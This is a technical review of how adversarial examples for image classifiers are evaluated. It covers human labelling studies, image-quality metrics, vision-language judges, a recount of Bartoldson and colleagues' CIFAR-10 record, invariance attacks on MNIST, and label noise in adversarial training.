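Bhattad and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion about cAdv. They showed people an attacked and an unattacked image for three seconds and asked which was more realistic. People chose the attacked image 47.6% of the time for the most convincing version of cAdv and 43.3% of the time for tAdv. A result of 50% would mean that they couldn't tell. Bhattad and colleagues reasonably concluded that people found it hard to distinguish the images, but the results don't show that the images were indistinguishable. Each percentage comes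 from at least 6,000 judgements, and if these were independent, 47.6% would be more than three standard errors below 50%.

Several differences between the studies could explain why cAdv did so much worse in SCOOTER. Bhattad and colleagues attacked a standard network, while Fazlija and colleagues attacked a robust one, which probably requires more conspicuous changes. SCOOTER also taught people what editing looks like, screened them for colour blindness and didn't limit them to three seconds. How noticeable an attack is can therefore depend on the network it targets and on how the study tests people.

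### Looking edited and losing the label

SCOOTER measures whether people notice a change to an image. It doesn't directly test whether the image keeps its original label, because participants never had to say what an image showed. Keeping the label is the first condition in Fazlija and colleagues' own definition of an adversarial example.

Ratings of how modified an image looks can't be used to infer whether it has kept its label. One NCF image shows a green lizard with a strong red tint. People would probably rate it "definitely modified", but it still shows a lizard, so it could be a valid test of object recognition. ACA produces new images that, according to Fazlija and colleagues, "only vaguely resemble" the originals and often show the main object in an abstract way. People found ACA's images harder to identify as modified than NCF's, but ACA's may be more likely to have lost their labels.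 ACA's 42.8% success rate counts any answer other than the original label as a success, so it could include images that nobody would call by that label.

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) measured both properties for generated pictures, mostly of scenes such as rooms and buildings. It tested two attacks, one that changed a picture's style and one that changed its fine detail.

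| Images | Majority gave the intended label | Judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, no attack | Not reported | 74.7% |
| Attack on fine detail | 99.7% | 74.3% |
| Attack on style | 98.7% | 70.8% |

Almost every image kept its label, although people judged more than a quarter of them fake. The attack did not cause most of those judgements, since people judged unattacked generated images fake nearly as often. Asking people only whether the images looked real would have greatly underestimated how many were valid.

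Kollovieh and colleagues asked 60 people to classify 200 CIFAR-10 images, with "Other / I don't know" as an extra option. They labeled each image with its most common answer.

| 50 images of each kind | Network correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Real photographs, attacked | 2% | 94% |
| Generated images | 94% | 94% |
| Generated images, attacked | 0% | 70% |

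In this direct test of the label, three of the 50 attacked photographs lost their label, compared with 15 of the 50 attacked generated images. With so few images, the 95% confidence intervals for the share that kept their label are wide, at about 84% to 98% for the photographs and 56% to 81% for the generated images. Everyone saw the attacked images first, so nobody could recognise them from a clean version. But people then had more practice by the time they saw the clean images, which may slightly exaggerate the effect of the attack.

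The 70% figure reflects how the researchers selected the images as well as the attack. They kept a generated image only if the network misclassified it after the attack. Selecting for the network's errors raises the share of invalid images, just as it raises the share of wrong labels in an ordinary test set. Without an attack, the network and the people each disagreed with the intended class on three of the 50 generated images. If these were the same three, keeping only the network's errors would have left only invalid images.

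*DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language and diffusion models to create altered test images, shows the same pattern. People found that the original label still held for 299 of 300 randomly chosen images, but for only 82.7% of a sample of images that the network had misclassified. Only the lower figure applies to the images that a benchmark counts as errors.

The 94% for attacked photographs is weak evidence about attacks that repaint a whole scene, because the average change had an ℓ2 norm of 0.68, just 36% above the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The human study also apparently used images made on a standard network. Kollovieh and colleagues separately report that their attack cut one robust network's accuracy to 38.9%, compared with 71.8% under a strong attack with an ordinary budget. Perturbations made on robust networks affect people more, so people would have to label those images before we could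 know how much of that drop comes from real mistakes by the network.

### Automated quality metrics

Human studies are slow, so researchers often rely on metrics that software can calculate. Some compare whole sets of images. The Fréchet distance, for example, uses a neural network to turn every image into a list of numbers, then measures how much the distribution of those numbers differs between the attacked and real sets. Other metrics compare each attacked image with its original.

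Fazlija and colleagues ranked their six attacks on eight metrics and combined the ranks into one score, where a higher score means better image quality.

| Attack, least noticeable first | Gap in human ratings | Combined metric score | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Successful images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 17 | 1,865 | About 240 |
| ACA | 1.87 | 11 | 793 | About 1,270 |
| SemAdv | 1.98 | 21 | 1,329 | About 420 |
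| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 21 | 696 | About 1,340 |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 19 | 548 | About 910 |
| NCF | 2.72 | 31 | 147 | About 2,730 |

The metrics ranked the attacks almost in reverse order of how well they avoided suspicion. NCF, which people noticed most easily, had the highest combined score by a wide margin, and the two attacks that people found least obvious had the lowest.

The ranking may partly reflect how often each attack succeeded (last column). Fréchet distances tend to be higher when a set contains fewer images. The two attacks with the fewest successful images have the highest distances, and NCF, with the most images, has the lowest. Comparing equal numbers of images from every attack would help to test this explanation.

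Metrics that compare individual images avoid this problem, but they didn't do well either. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them against people's ratings. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 (1 would be perfect agreement) with the ratings for SemAdv. For AdvPP it was 0.10, and for cAdv it was slightly negative. Some correlations may be low because each image had few ratings. NCF's images had fewer than two each on average, which makes the human scores very noisy. But AdvPP's images had about ten each, so noise is a less convincing explanation for the low correlation there.

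A metric that predicted these ratings perfectly would still measure only how edited an image looks. None of the 15 metrics takes the original label as input, so none can directly check whether a picture of a lizard still shows a lizard.

### AI models as raters

A vision-language model can answer questions about an image, which makes it a more promising substitute for human raters. Bartoldson and colleagues used GPT-4 in this way. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, much the same instructions they gave their human participants and asked it to rate every image from −2 to +2. Rating 2,966 images cost about $4.90, compared with about $293 for a human study of one attack.

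| Images | GPT-4o's average rating | People's average rating | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.81 | 0.87 | 95.8% |
| NCF | −1.50 | −1.69 | 94.7% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | −1.67 | 90.2% |
| SemAdv | −0.91 | −1.06 | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | −1.39 | 88.7% |
| ACA | −0.63 | −1.16 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | −0.52 | 29.5% |

Accuracy here means the share of real images given a positive rating, or of attacked images given a negative one. GPT-4o did well on four attacks, but on average it rated AdvPP's images as real, while people rated them as modified. Fazlija and colleagues suggest using it as a cheap first screen. If it flags most of an attack's images, people will probably notice the changes too, but otherwise researchers still need to ask people.

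Newer models are better at related tasks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than the best human rater at detecting flaws in AI-generated images. But this task is closer to the question in SCOOTER than to checking whether an image keeps its label, because an image of a five-legged horse is flawed but still shows a horse.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used a model to grade answers to questions about images and compared its grades with those of a person who hadn't seen them. The two agreed on 99.0% of 300 items. In all three disagreements, the model rejected an answer that the person accepted. This is a good way to validate an automated judge, but the task was much easier than checking an attacked image. The model was given the benchmark's correct answer and only had to decide whether another answer matched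 it. A validity study has to check whether the benchmark's answer is still correct after the attack.

A judge model that looks at attacked images may itself be vulnerable to the attack. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) showed that changes of at most 4/255 could make Qwen3-VL, a recent vision-language model, describe content that wasn't in the original picture. Suppose an attack makes a classifier answer "dog" for a photograph of a horse, and the judge also answers "dog". We can't tell from the judge's answer whether the image now really looks like a dog, which would make the attack invalid, or still looks like a horse to people and has fooled both models.

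This can badly distort a validity study. Suppose a classifier gets 1,000 attacked images wrong, and people would say that 100 of them have lost their original label. The judge correctly rejects 90 of those 100, but the attack also fools it into rejecting 180 of the other 900. It therefore rejects 27% of the images as invalid when only 10% are, and two-thirds of the images it rejects are valid attacks. Removing the rejected images would make the classifier look more robust by deleting attacks that work on several models, which are among the most important to keep.

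The problem is worst when the judge is also the model under test. The model's answer is then checked against its own label, so the two always match and no attack can succeed.

A judge with a different design from the classifier reduces this risk but can't remove it, because some attacks fool many different models. Researchers who want to use a judge should therefore have people label a random sample of the attacked images, and report how often the judge rejects valid images and how often it accepts invalid ones. They need a new sample for each attack, because good results on one attack don't reliably predict good results on the next. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, ranged from 29.5% to 94.7% across attacks on the same set of photographs.

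## Recounting a benchmark after removing invalid images: the CIFAR-10 case

Attacks with a size limit need human checks too. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a new record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, then examined the attacked images that their network had got wrong. They judged that 727 no longer showed the labelled object. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. How much the higher figure means depends on who labelled the images, which images they saw and how the team handled the invalid ones.

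### What people saw

The network has 366 million weights, and the team trained it on CIFAR-10 images and 300 million computer-generated ones. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it gave the original label for 7,371 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members labelled the attacked and clean versions of the other 2,629 images, working at home or in the office over several days.

Participants viewed the attacked version of each picture on a web page, chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence. They then did the same for the clean version. GPT-4 labelled only the attacked versions.

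| Labeller | Attacked images given the original label | Share of 2,629 |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1,160 | 44% |
| Average of the three people | About 1,675 | 64% |

The network scores zero because the team chose only images it misclassified. GPT-4's higher score doesn't mean it is more robust, since AutoAttack computed the perturbations against the network, not GPT-4.

Because the same people labeled both versions of each image, their answers on the clean versions provide a baseline for the same images that were attacked. But the web page may have influenced their answers. Its heading was "Guess the perturbed image!", so participants knew that the first version was the altered one. A running score gave them feedback on attacked images, which could have helped them learn what the attack does. The clean version came straight afterwards, so someone who had just answered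 "dog" may have been slower to recognize a horse.

### Deceptive and ambiguous images

Under the team's rule (two of the four raters, or one confident rater), 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. About 284 of the invalid images (39%) were deceptive, meaning that most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. If the raters had guessed at random, about 20 of the 727 would have been deceptive.

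The published examples include a cat that looks like a bird and a deer that looks like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues report that the original animals are much clearer in the clean images, which have no trace of the features that misled people. An attack that changes each pixel value by at most eight levels can therefore add features of a different animal as well as blur the original.

They call the other 443 or so images ambiguous. In one, the network mistook a bird for an airplane. But this group may also include clear images. If all three people said "deer" and the network said "dog", the image would fail the test for deception even though it clearly showed a wrong class.

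### Redoing the arithmetic

Removing the 727 images leaves 9,273. The network's correct answers stay the same, so its score becomes 7,371 ÷ 9,273, or 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate how well people would do on the whole attacked test set. They assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right, and add the average number of the rest that people labelled correctly.

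| | All images | Without the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,273 |
| Network correct | 7,371 (73.71%) | 7,371 (79.49%) |
| Network wrong | 2,629 | 1,902 |
| Average person correct on those | About 1,675 (64%) | About 1,574 (83%) |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The two human figures imply that the average person gave the original label for about 101 of the 727 invalid images, or 14%. That is nearly twice the 7.7% expected if everyone had guessed with low confidence, which suggests that some of these images still contained a trace of the original object. The expected rate is below the 10% for guessing among ten classes because an image counts as valid if two people guess its original label, which removes many lucky guesses from the invalid group.

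Under the rule, at most one person labeled each invalid image correctly. The three people averaged 101 correct answers each, or about 303 in total, so about 303 of the invalid images had one person who gave the original label, and the other 424 or so had none. With these counts, we can recalculate the score under different rules.

| Images removed | Number | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.7% |
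| Those for which no person gave the original label | About 424 | 77.0% |
| Those that fail the team's rule | 727 | 79.5% |
| Those for which fewer than two of the three people gave it | 727 to about 1,220 | 79.5% to 84% |

The last row is a range because the published totals don't show how many valid images only one person recognised. The number could be as high as about 490. Choosing a different reasonable rule can therefore change the network's score by several points, more than the gap between most neighbouring leaderboard entries.

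### Mistakes that the attack did not cause

People also misread some of the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and at least 21% lower for each person. People were right about roughly 89% of the clean versions if the 25% means percentage points, or 85% if it means a relative drop.

The average person therefore made about 300 to 400 mistakes on the clean versions and 954 on the attacked ones. The attack added about 560 to 660 mistakes, or 5.6 to 6.6 percentage points of the whole test set. Subtracting the estimated human accuracy of 90.46% from 100% gives a higher figure, 9.5 points, because it includes the mistakes people also made on the clean versions.

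Dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy, to allow for images that people couldn't recognize even before the attack, gives an effect of 25% to 28%. That is close to the 27.7% of images that failed the validity rule, so 727 is a plausible estimate of the size of the problem. But the 727 may include images whose labels were already wrong before the attack, because the rule ignores people's answers on the clean versions. Larger studies of unaltered CIFAR-10 images suggest that most people reject the label for between 80 and 210 of the 10,000. Even if all of those were among the 727, more than 500 failures would still be due to the attack.

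The 2,629 images include the 632 test images (6.32%) that the network got wrong even without an attack. The standard AutoAttack software doesn't alter images that the network already misclassifies, so unless the team attacked these separately, almost a quarter of the "attacked" images were identical to the clean ones. In that case, people's extra mistakes all came from the other 1,997 images, and the attack misled the average person on about three in ten of those.

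### The 7,371 images that nobody checked

Let q be the share of the other 7,371 attacked images that people would label correctly. Estimated human accuracy on the whole set is then

$$\frac{7{,}371\,q + 1{,}675}{10{,}000}$$

Bartoldson and colleagues set q at 1, which is too high. People usually mislabel 5% to 6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, which is 500 to 600 images in the test set. If 300 to 400 of those mistakes are among the 2,629 images, the remaining 100 to 300 should be among the 7,371. Those mistakes alone would lower the human figure to between 87% and 89%.

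The attack may lower the human figure further. AutoAttack also perturbed these 7,371 images without changing the network's output. People might no longer see a horse in some of the perturbed images that the network still labels "horse". Each extra 1% of these images that people misread would lower the human figure by another 0.74 points.

The network's corrected score is less sensitive to this. If 5% of the 7,371 images were also invalid and the team had removed them, the score would fall from 79.5% to 78.6%. So the network's score on valid images is probably higher than 73.71%, but the human figure of 90.46% is probably too high.

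It is also imprecise because only three people took part. If observers vary as much as assumed earlier for a study of this size, the 95% interval for the wider population is about 85% to 96%. All three were insiders, which could have biased their answers in either direction.

### The predicted plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues give a second reason to believe in a limit near 90%. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In its simplest form it is

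$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The last two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they become. For generated pictures as good as real ones, the team estimated E at 0.48, A at 6.69, B at 9.89, α at 0.24 and β at 0.23. Doubling N therefore removes only about 15% of the second term, and doubling D removes about 15% of the third.

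They converted loss into accuracy under attack with a straight line fitted to their results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For 316 million weights and 100 million perfect pictures, the two shrinking terms are about 0.06 and 0.14, so the loss is 0.68 and the predicted accuracy is between 74% and 75%. With unlimited weights and data, the loss falls to 0.48 and the predicted accuracy rises to 89.8%. That is less than a percentage point below the human figure of 90.46%, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the match as support for both results.

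The plateau moves when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Loss that remains | Predicted plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Main formula, perfect generated pictures | 0.48 | 89.8% |
| Alternative formula, perfect generated pictures | 0.52 | 86.8% |
| Main formula, pictures from one of the best actual generators | 0.56 | 83.8% |
| Alternative formula, pictures from the same generator | 0.55 | 84.5% |

These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, and accuracy under AutoAttack tends to be about a point lower. Extending the straight line so far beyond the data is also risky. It fits the team's trained networks very well, but it predicts 126% accuracy at a loss of zero, so the relationship can't stay linear all the way. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

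The formula is more trustworthy closer to the data. It suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many weights then beat that record by about a point with the same amount of computation. That is good evidence for the advice on how to allocate a fixed amount of training computation, but little evidence about what happens with unlimited computation.

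Even an exact match would be hard to interpret. The plateau is a prediction for a network facing attacks made against that network. The human figure describes people looking at images made to fool a network, which is a much weaker observer than they are. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this doesn't show how people would do if someone attacked them directly. The human figure also depends heavily on the choice of network. If the network had scored 60% and people had still recognised 64% of its failures, the same calculation would have given a human accuracy of about 85%, while the predicted plateau would have stayed the same.

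A plateau could also have other causes, such as a limitation of this type of network or of adversarial training. The match therefore adds little to the evidence for invalid images, which comes almost entirely from the human study.

### Is 73.71% still the record?

In early April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the network first by each entry's lowest known score, but two other networks had higher scores under AutoAttack alone.

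| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | Not on the leaderboard |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a step before each activation function in the network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The step replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself, so small changes to that value have no effect. It also makes the gradient zero there, which can stall a gradient-based attack. RobustBench lists a stronger attack that approximates this step when calculating gradients, which lowers the score to 73.10%. Bunzel called MeanSparse the most robust network, based on the AutoAttack column in July 2026.

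*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, presents ViT-L/2. This network is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Nothing in the published design is obviously meant to block gradients, so I would trust its 74.97% more than the 75.28% for MeanSparse. But ViT-L/2 is unlisted, so it has had less outside scrutiny.

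Nobody can calculate a corrected score for either rival from the existing human data. Bartoldson and colleagues chose the 727 images from their own network's failures, so removing the same test images for every network would favour theirs. If a second network also scored 73.71% but gave the original label to the attacked versions of 300 of those images, its score after the removal would be 7,071 ÷ 9,273, or 76.3%, compared with 79.5% for the first network.

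### Has anyone repeated the study?

No published study appears to have repeated the labelling with outside observers. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to widen their study with a public website, the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, where visitors label the attacked and then the clean version of 25 images. More observers would help, but the quiz first tells them that the perturbations trick people and shows a horse that becomes a dog. Visitors also choose to take part, and 25 images are too few to recalculate a score based on 2,629.

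The closest later evidence concerns CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an earlier evaluation had broken a network using perturbations larger than the rules allowed. With the limit of 8/255 enforced, the attacks left more than 20% of the network's answers unchanged, instead of almost none. Some successful attacks had also changed what people saw. Observers overwhelmingly called an attacked image of a house a road, as the network did, and saw an attacked image of the sea as a mountain.

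These examples come from a different dataset and network, so the original finding is less likely to be a quirk of one team's model. They don't help estimate how common such images are. The note also involves a conflict of interest, since a defence looks better if some of the attacks that beat it don't count.

Later work on human evaluation has mostly addressed other questions. Fazlija and colleagues' 2025 protocol could supply outside observers and attention checks, but it would need an extra question about what each image shows.

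### How to repair the score

The team's own remedy is simply to delete the invalid images. Deleting 727 of the network's failures at random would also have produced exactly 79.49%. Only the human judgements justify deleting these particular images, so the corrected figure can be no more reliable than those judgements.

Relabelling images keeps more information than deleting them. On the roughly 284 deceptive images, the network gave the same answer as most people. If we count those answers as correct and delete only the ambiguous images, the score becomes 7,655 ÷ 9,557, or 80.1%. But for a fair score, people would also have to relabel the images that the network was marked as getting right.

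Another approach is to keep every image and compare the network with people. Dividing 73.71% by 90.46% would put the network at 81% of human accuracy, but this ratio is unreliable because the human figure counts all 7,371 of the network's correct answers as correct for people too. To measure human accuracy, people would have to label a random sample of all the attacked images, including those that did not fool the network. Even then, the ratio could hide differences in which images each gets wrong, since a network and a group of people could both score 88% while making mistakes on entirely different images.

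Lowering the budget for every image would leave fewer invalid ones, but it would also weaken the attack on the large majority of images that keep their labels at 8/255, and the scores would no longer be comparable with years of earlier results. The right limit is also hard to choose. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people whether images at various budgets had been perturbed, but a limit based on what people notice would probably be stricter than necessary.

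Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer future attacks to produce only valid images, but such an attack would need a way to predict what people would see at every step. AutoAttack can try thousands of versions of a single picture, far too many for people to check. Using a second robust network instead would be risky, because Reznik and colleagues found that such networks often disagree with people about which class an image shows.

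A more practical compromise is to reduce the budget only for images that fail the human check. If people no longer see a horse at 8/255, researchers could rerun the attack at 6/255, then at 4/255, until people see the horse again, and score the network on that version. This keeps the image in the test and could still expose a real mistake. For the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy would lie between 73.71%, if it misclassified all 727 replacements, and 80.98%, if it classified them all correctly.

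The upper end is unlikely, because some of the 727 pictures are probably among the 632 that the network misclassified without any attack. Those would still count as errors under a smaller perturbation budget. If people can recognize what the clean picture shows, the network made a real mistake, and deleting the image would hide it.

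## When the label changes and the model's answer does not

If an attack turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a dog and the network still answers "horse", its wrong answer is scored as correct. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer for every image. If that answer is "horse", the classifier is scored as correct on every perturbed picture of a horse, even one that now shows a ship.

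Jacobsen and colleagues' more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns pixels with brightness below 0.5 black and those above 0.5 white. This makes it very robust in the ℓ∞ norm, because most perturbations don't push a pixel across the threshold. But people can see strokes that the threshold removes. The researchers show a 1 and a 4 that look completely different to a person but become identical after this step.

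### How to turn one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested real networks for this failure. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could resist large perturbations. One of their attacks limits the ℓ0 norm, which is the number of pixels that change. Starting from an 8, for example, it works like this:

1. Take the training digits with other labels and make rotated, shifted, slanted and resized versions of them. The rotations are at most 20 degrees and the shifts at most six pixels, so people should still read each digit the same way.
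2. Find the version closest to the 8. In the published example, it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two pictures differ by more than half the brightness scale, and group these pixels into clusters.
4. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates, some of which change too little to make a 3 and some of which add pixels that a 3 doesn't need.
5. Use an image generator trained on digits to score how plausible each candidate is, and keep the best.

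Choosing among clusters roughly halved the number of changed pixels. Successful images differed from the originals in 25.9 of 784 pixels on average.

The ℓ∞ attack is simpler. It picks a class that the digit can plausibly become, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and finds a close match as before. It then moves every pixel towards the matching digit by as much as the budget allows.

Neither attack uses the network under test, so the same human labels can be used to test any number of networks. One member of the team also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

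### What people saw

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new digit.

| Images | Share with a new label |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| ℓ0 attack | 55% |
| ℓ∞ attack at 0.3 | 21% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ attack at 0.4 | 37% |
| ℓ∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Observers agreed unusually well on the 100 unaltered digits. They all gave the same answer for 98, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. So the alterations, rather than careless or confused observers, almost certainly caused the new labels.

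The jump from 26% to 88% for the handmade images probably has to do with contrast. At a budget of 0.3, an editor can dim a white stroke to 0.7 and brighten the black background beside it to 0.3, which leaves 40% of the original contrast. At 0.4, only 20% is left, so the old stroke is much easier to hide. The automated attack used this much less effectively than a person did, so its 37% understates how many labels could change at that budget.

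### More robust networks agreed with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues then ran six networks on the images whose label had changed. The table compares each network's ordinary robust accuracy, scored against the original labels, with how often its answer matched the new label people gave. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences that classify an image by how well a model of each digit can reproduce it. Binary-ABS also applies the black-or-white threshold.

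| Network | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Gave people's new label at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Gave people's new label at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 of 2 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Defence against ℓ0 changes | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |

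A leaderboard based on the 0.3 budget would rank the adversarially trained network and Binary-ABS highest, but neither gave people's label for any of these images. This is expected for Binary-ABS, because a change of 0.4 can't move a pure black or pure white pixel past 0.5.

The samples are small. The percentages are consistent with sets of 21 images at 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so the standard network's 33% at 0.3 would be seven images. But it matched people more often than all five defended networks did at both budgets. It also did so on the ℓ0 images, where it matched people 80% of the time, compared with 27% to 58% for the defended networks.

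The table is weaker evidence that more robust models agree with people less, since three of the defences resist ℓ∞ attacks poorly and still had low agreement. Tramèr and colleagues tested this more directly by training one network design with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The networks agreed with people less often as the training budget rose, and even those trained with small budgets agreed less often than the standard network.

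The training also did harm at perturbation sizes where it gave little protection. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy under an ordinary attack at 0.3, but it was still worse than the standard network at changing its answer when a perturbation of 0.3 or more changed the label.

### A sound proof of the wrong claim

Ordinary robust accuracy depends on the attacks that someone tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget. Zhang and colleagues published one for MNIST in 2019, with a guarantee of at least 87% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. For each test digit x with original label y that the certificate covers, the proof establishes that

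$$f(x') = y \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le 0.4$$

A reader who hears "87% robust accuracy" probably takes this to mean that the network is right about all those images, which would be

$$f(x') = O(x') \quad\text{for every such } x' \text{ that has a label}$$

The second statement follows from the first only if O(x') = y for every x' within the budget. The proof shows only that the network's answer stays the same, so it doesn't involve what people see.

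| Images at 0.4 | Network gave the original label | Network gave people's label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from the automated attack | 96% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | Not reported | 12% |

These are the scores to expect from a network whose answers don't change when the images are altered. People agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that kept giving the original labels would score 63% and 12%. Tramèr and colleagues describe 12% as no better than chance, but the network gets that score by consistently giving the label that was right before the alteration, not by guessing.

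If any image within the budget has a new label, the certificate for that digit proves that the network gets that image wrong. At least 87% of test digits have a certificate, and a person with an editor could change the label of about 88% of digits, so at least 75% of digits belong to both groups. The network's accuracy against someone who may change the label is therefore at most about 25%. This limit is approximate because the 88% comes from only 50 digits, but it is far below 87%.

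### How a network can ignore the digit and still score well

A network can disregard changes this large and still classify ordinary digits almost perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the dataset. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so properties that have little to do with a digit's identity can still predict it. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is fairly predictive of an 8 in MNIST and hard to alter with a budget of 0.4, but it would be a poor way to recognise an 8 elsewhere.

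They make the argument exact with a toy problem. Suppose the true label depends only on the sign of one number, which is either +0.5 or −0.5. A second number, either +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but matches it about 95% of the time in the tidied dataset. A classifier that uses only the second number is therefore right about 95% of the time on that dataset. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can't change the second number's sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy is also about 95%. But the attacker can move the first number from +0.5 to −0.49, which reverses the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

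This flaw doesn't show up on the test data, because they come from the same tidied collection as the training data. A partial remedy is to vary the training images in ways that don't affect the label. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted digits during adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, though those trained with large perturbation budgets still agreed less often than a standard network. The networks also became harder to train at large budgets, as expected if some of the required answers are wrong.

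### Training on labels that are out of date

Adversarial training can teach this error directly. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues used their training attack to make a picture that could pass for either a horse or a dog. The loss for such a picture falls only if the network moves its answer back towards "horse", which it can do by giving less weight to the features that make people see a dog.

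The loss that Bartoldson and colleagues used compares the network's output for the attacked picture with its output for the clean one, so the old label still sets the target, but less directly. They call their finding preliminary. They show one picture and didn't count how many training images had the same problem. They suggest removing invalid images from training as well as from the benchmark.

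A label can be partly out of date even if most people would still choose it. Suppose 90 out of 100 people call an attacked picture a horse and ten call it a dog. Training treats it as certainly a horse. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, show that if the attack does this to every training picture, the effect is like having at least 10% wrong labels. They also derive a minimum for the share of wrong labels, p_e:

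$$p_e \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{2L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma_M}{4} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here q is the average probability of the correct label on clean images, so it is 1 if none of them is ambiguous. L, σ_m and σ_M describe how quickly the probability of the original label changes around an image. The last term accounts for the limited number of training images, N, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For small budgets, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images. This version assumes that the attack uses a classifier that knows the true probabilities. Dong and colleagues add further error terms for real networks.

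They use this to explain why robust accuracy on test images often starts to fall if adversarial training goes on too long. In one experiment, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and then trained a network on the perturbed images in the ordinary way. With an attack budget of 16/255, the network's test error eventually rose. It did not rise when they trained on clean images or on images with much larger random noise. This fits the idea that the damage comes from changing what the picture shows, not from perturbation as such.

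One proposed remedy is to train a robust network first, then train a second network using a mixture of the first network's class probabilities and the original label.

| Robust accuracy, best and at the end of training | Original labels | Adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.4%, then 41.4% | 49.1%, then 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8%, then 19.8% | 26.4%, then 26.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.2%, then 15.4% | 18.3%, then 18.4% |

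The late drop almost disappears, but this is only indirect evidence about outdated labels. Nobody labelled the attacked images, and less certain labels might reduce overfitting for other reasons. The scores in the table also use the original labels, so they don't measure whether the second network matches people's answers any better.

### Training on digits that people have relabelled

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) used human labels in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They made 500 altered MNIST digits with the algorithm published by Tramèr and colleagues, had ten people label them, and used the most common answer as the label. For comparison, they also trained networks on images with the algorithm's labels, which they describe as the labels of the original images.

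| Training | Clean digits | Ordinary attack at 0.3 | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of image together, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

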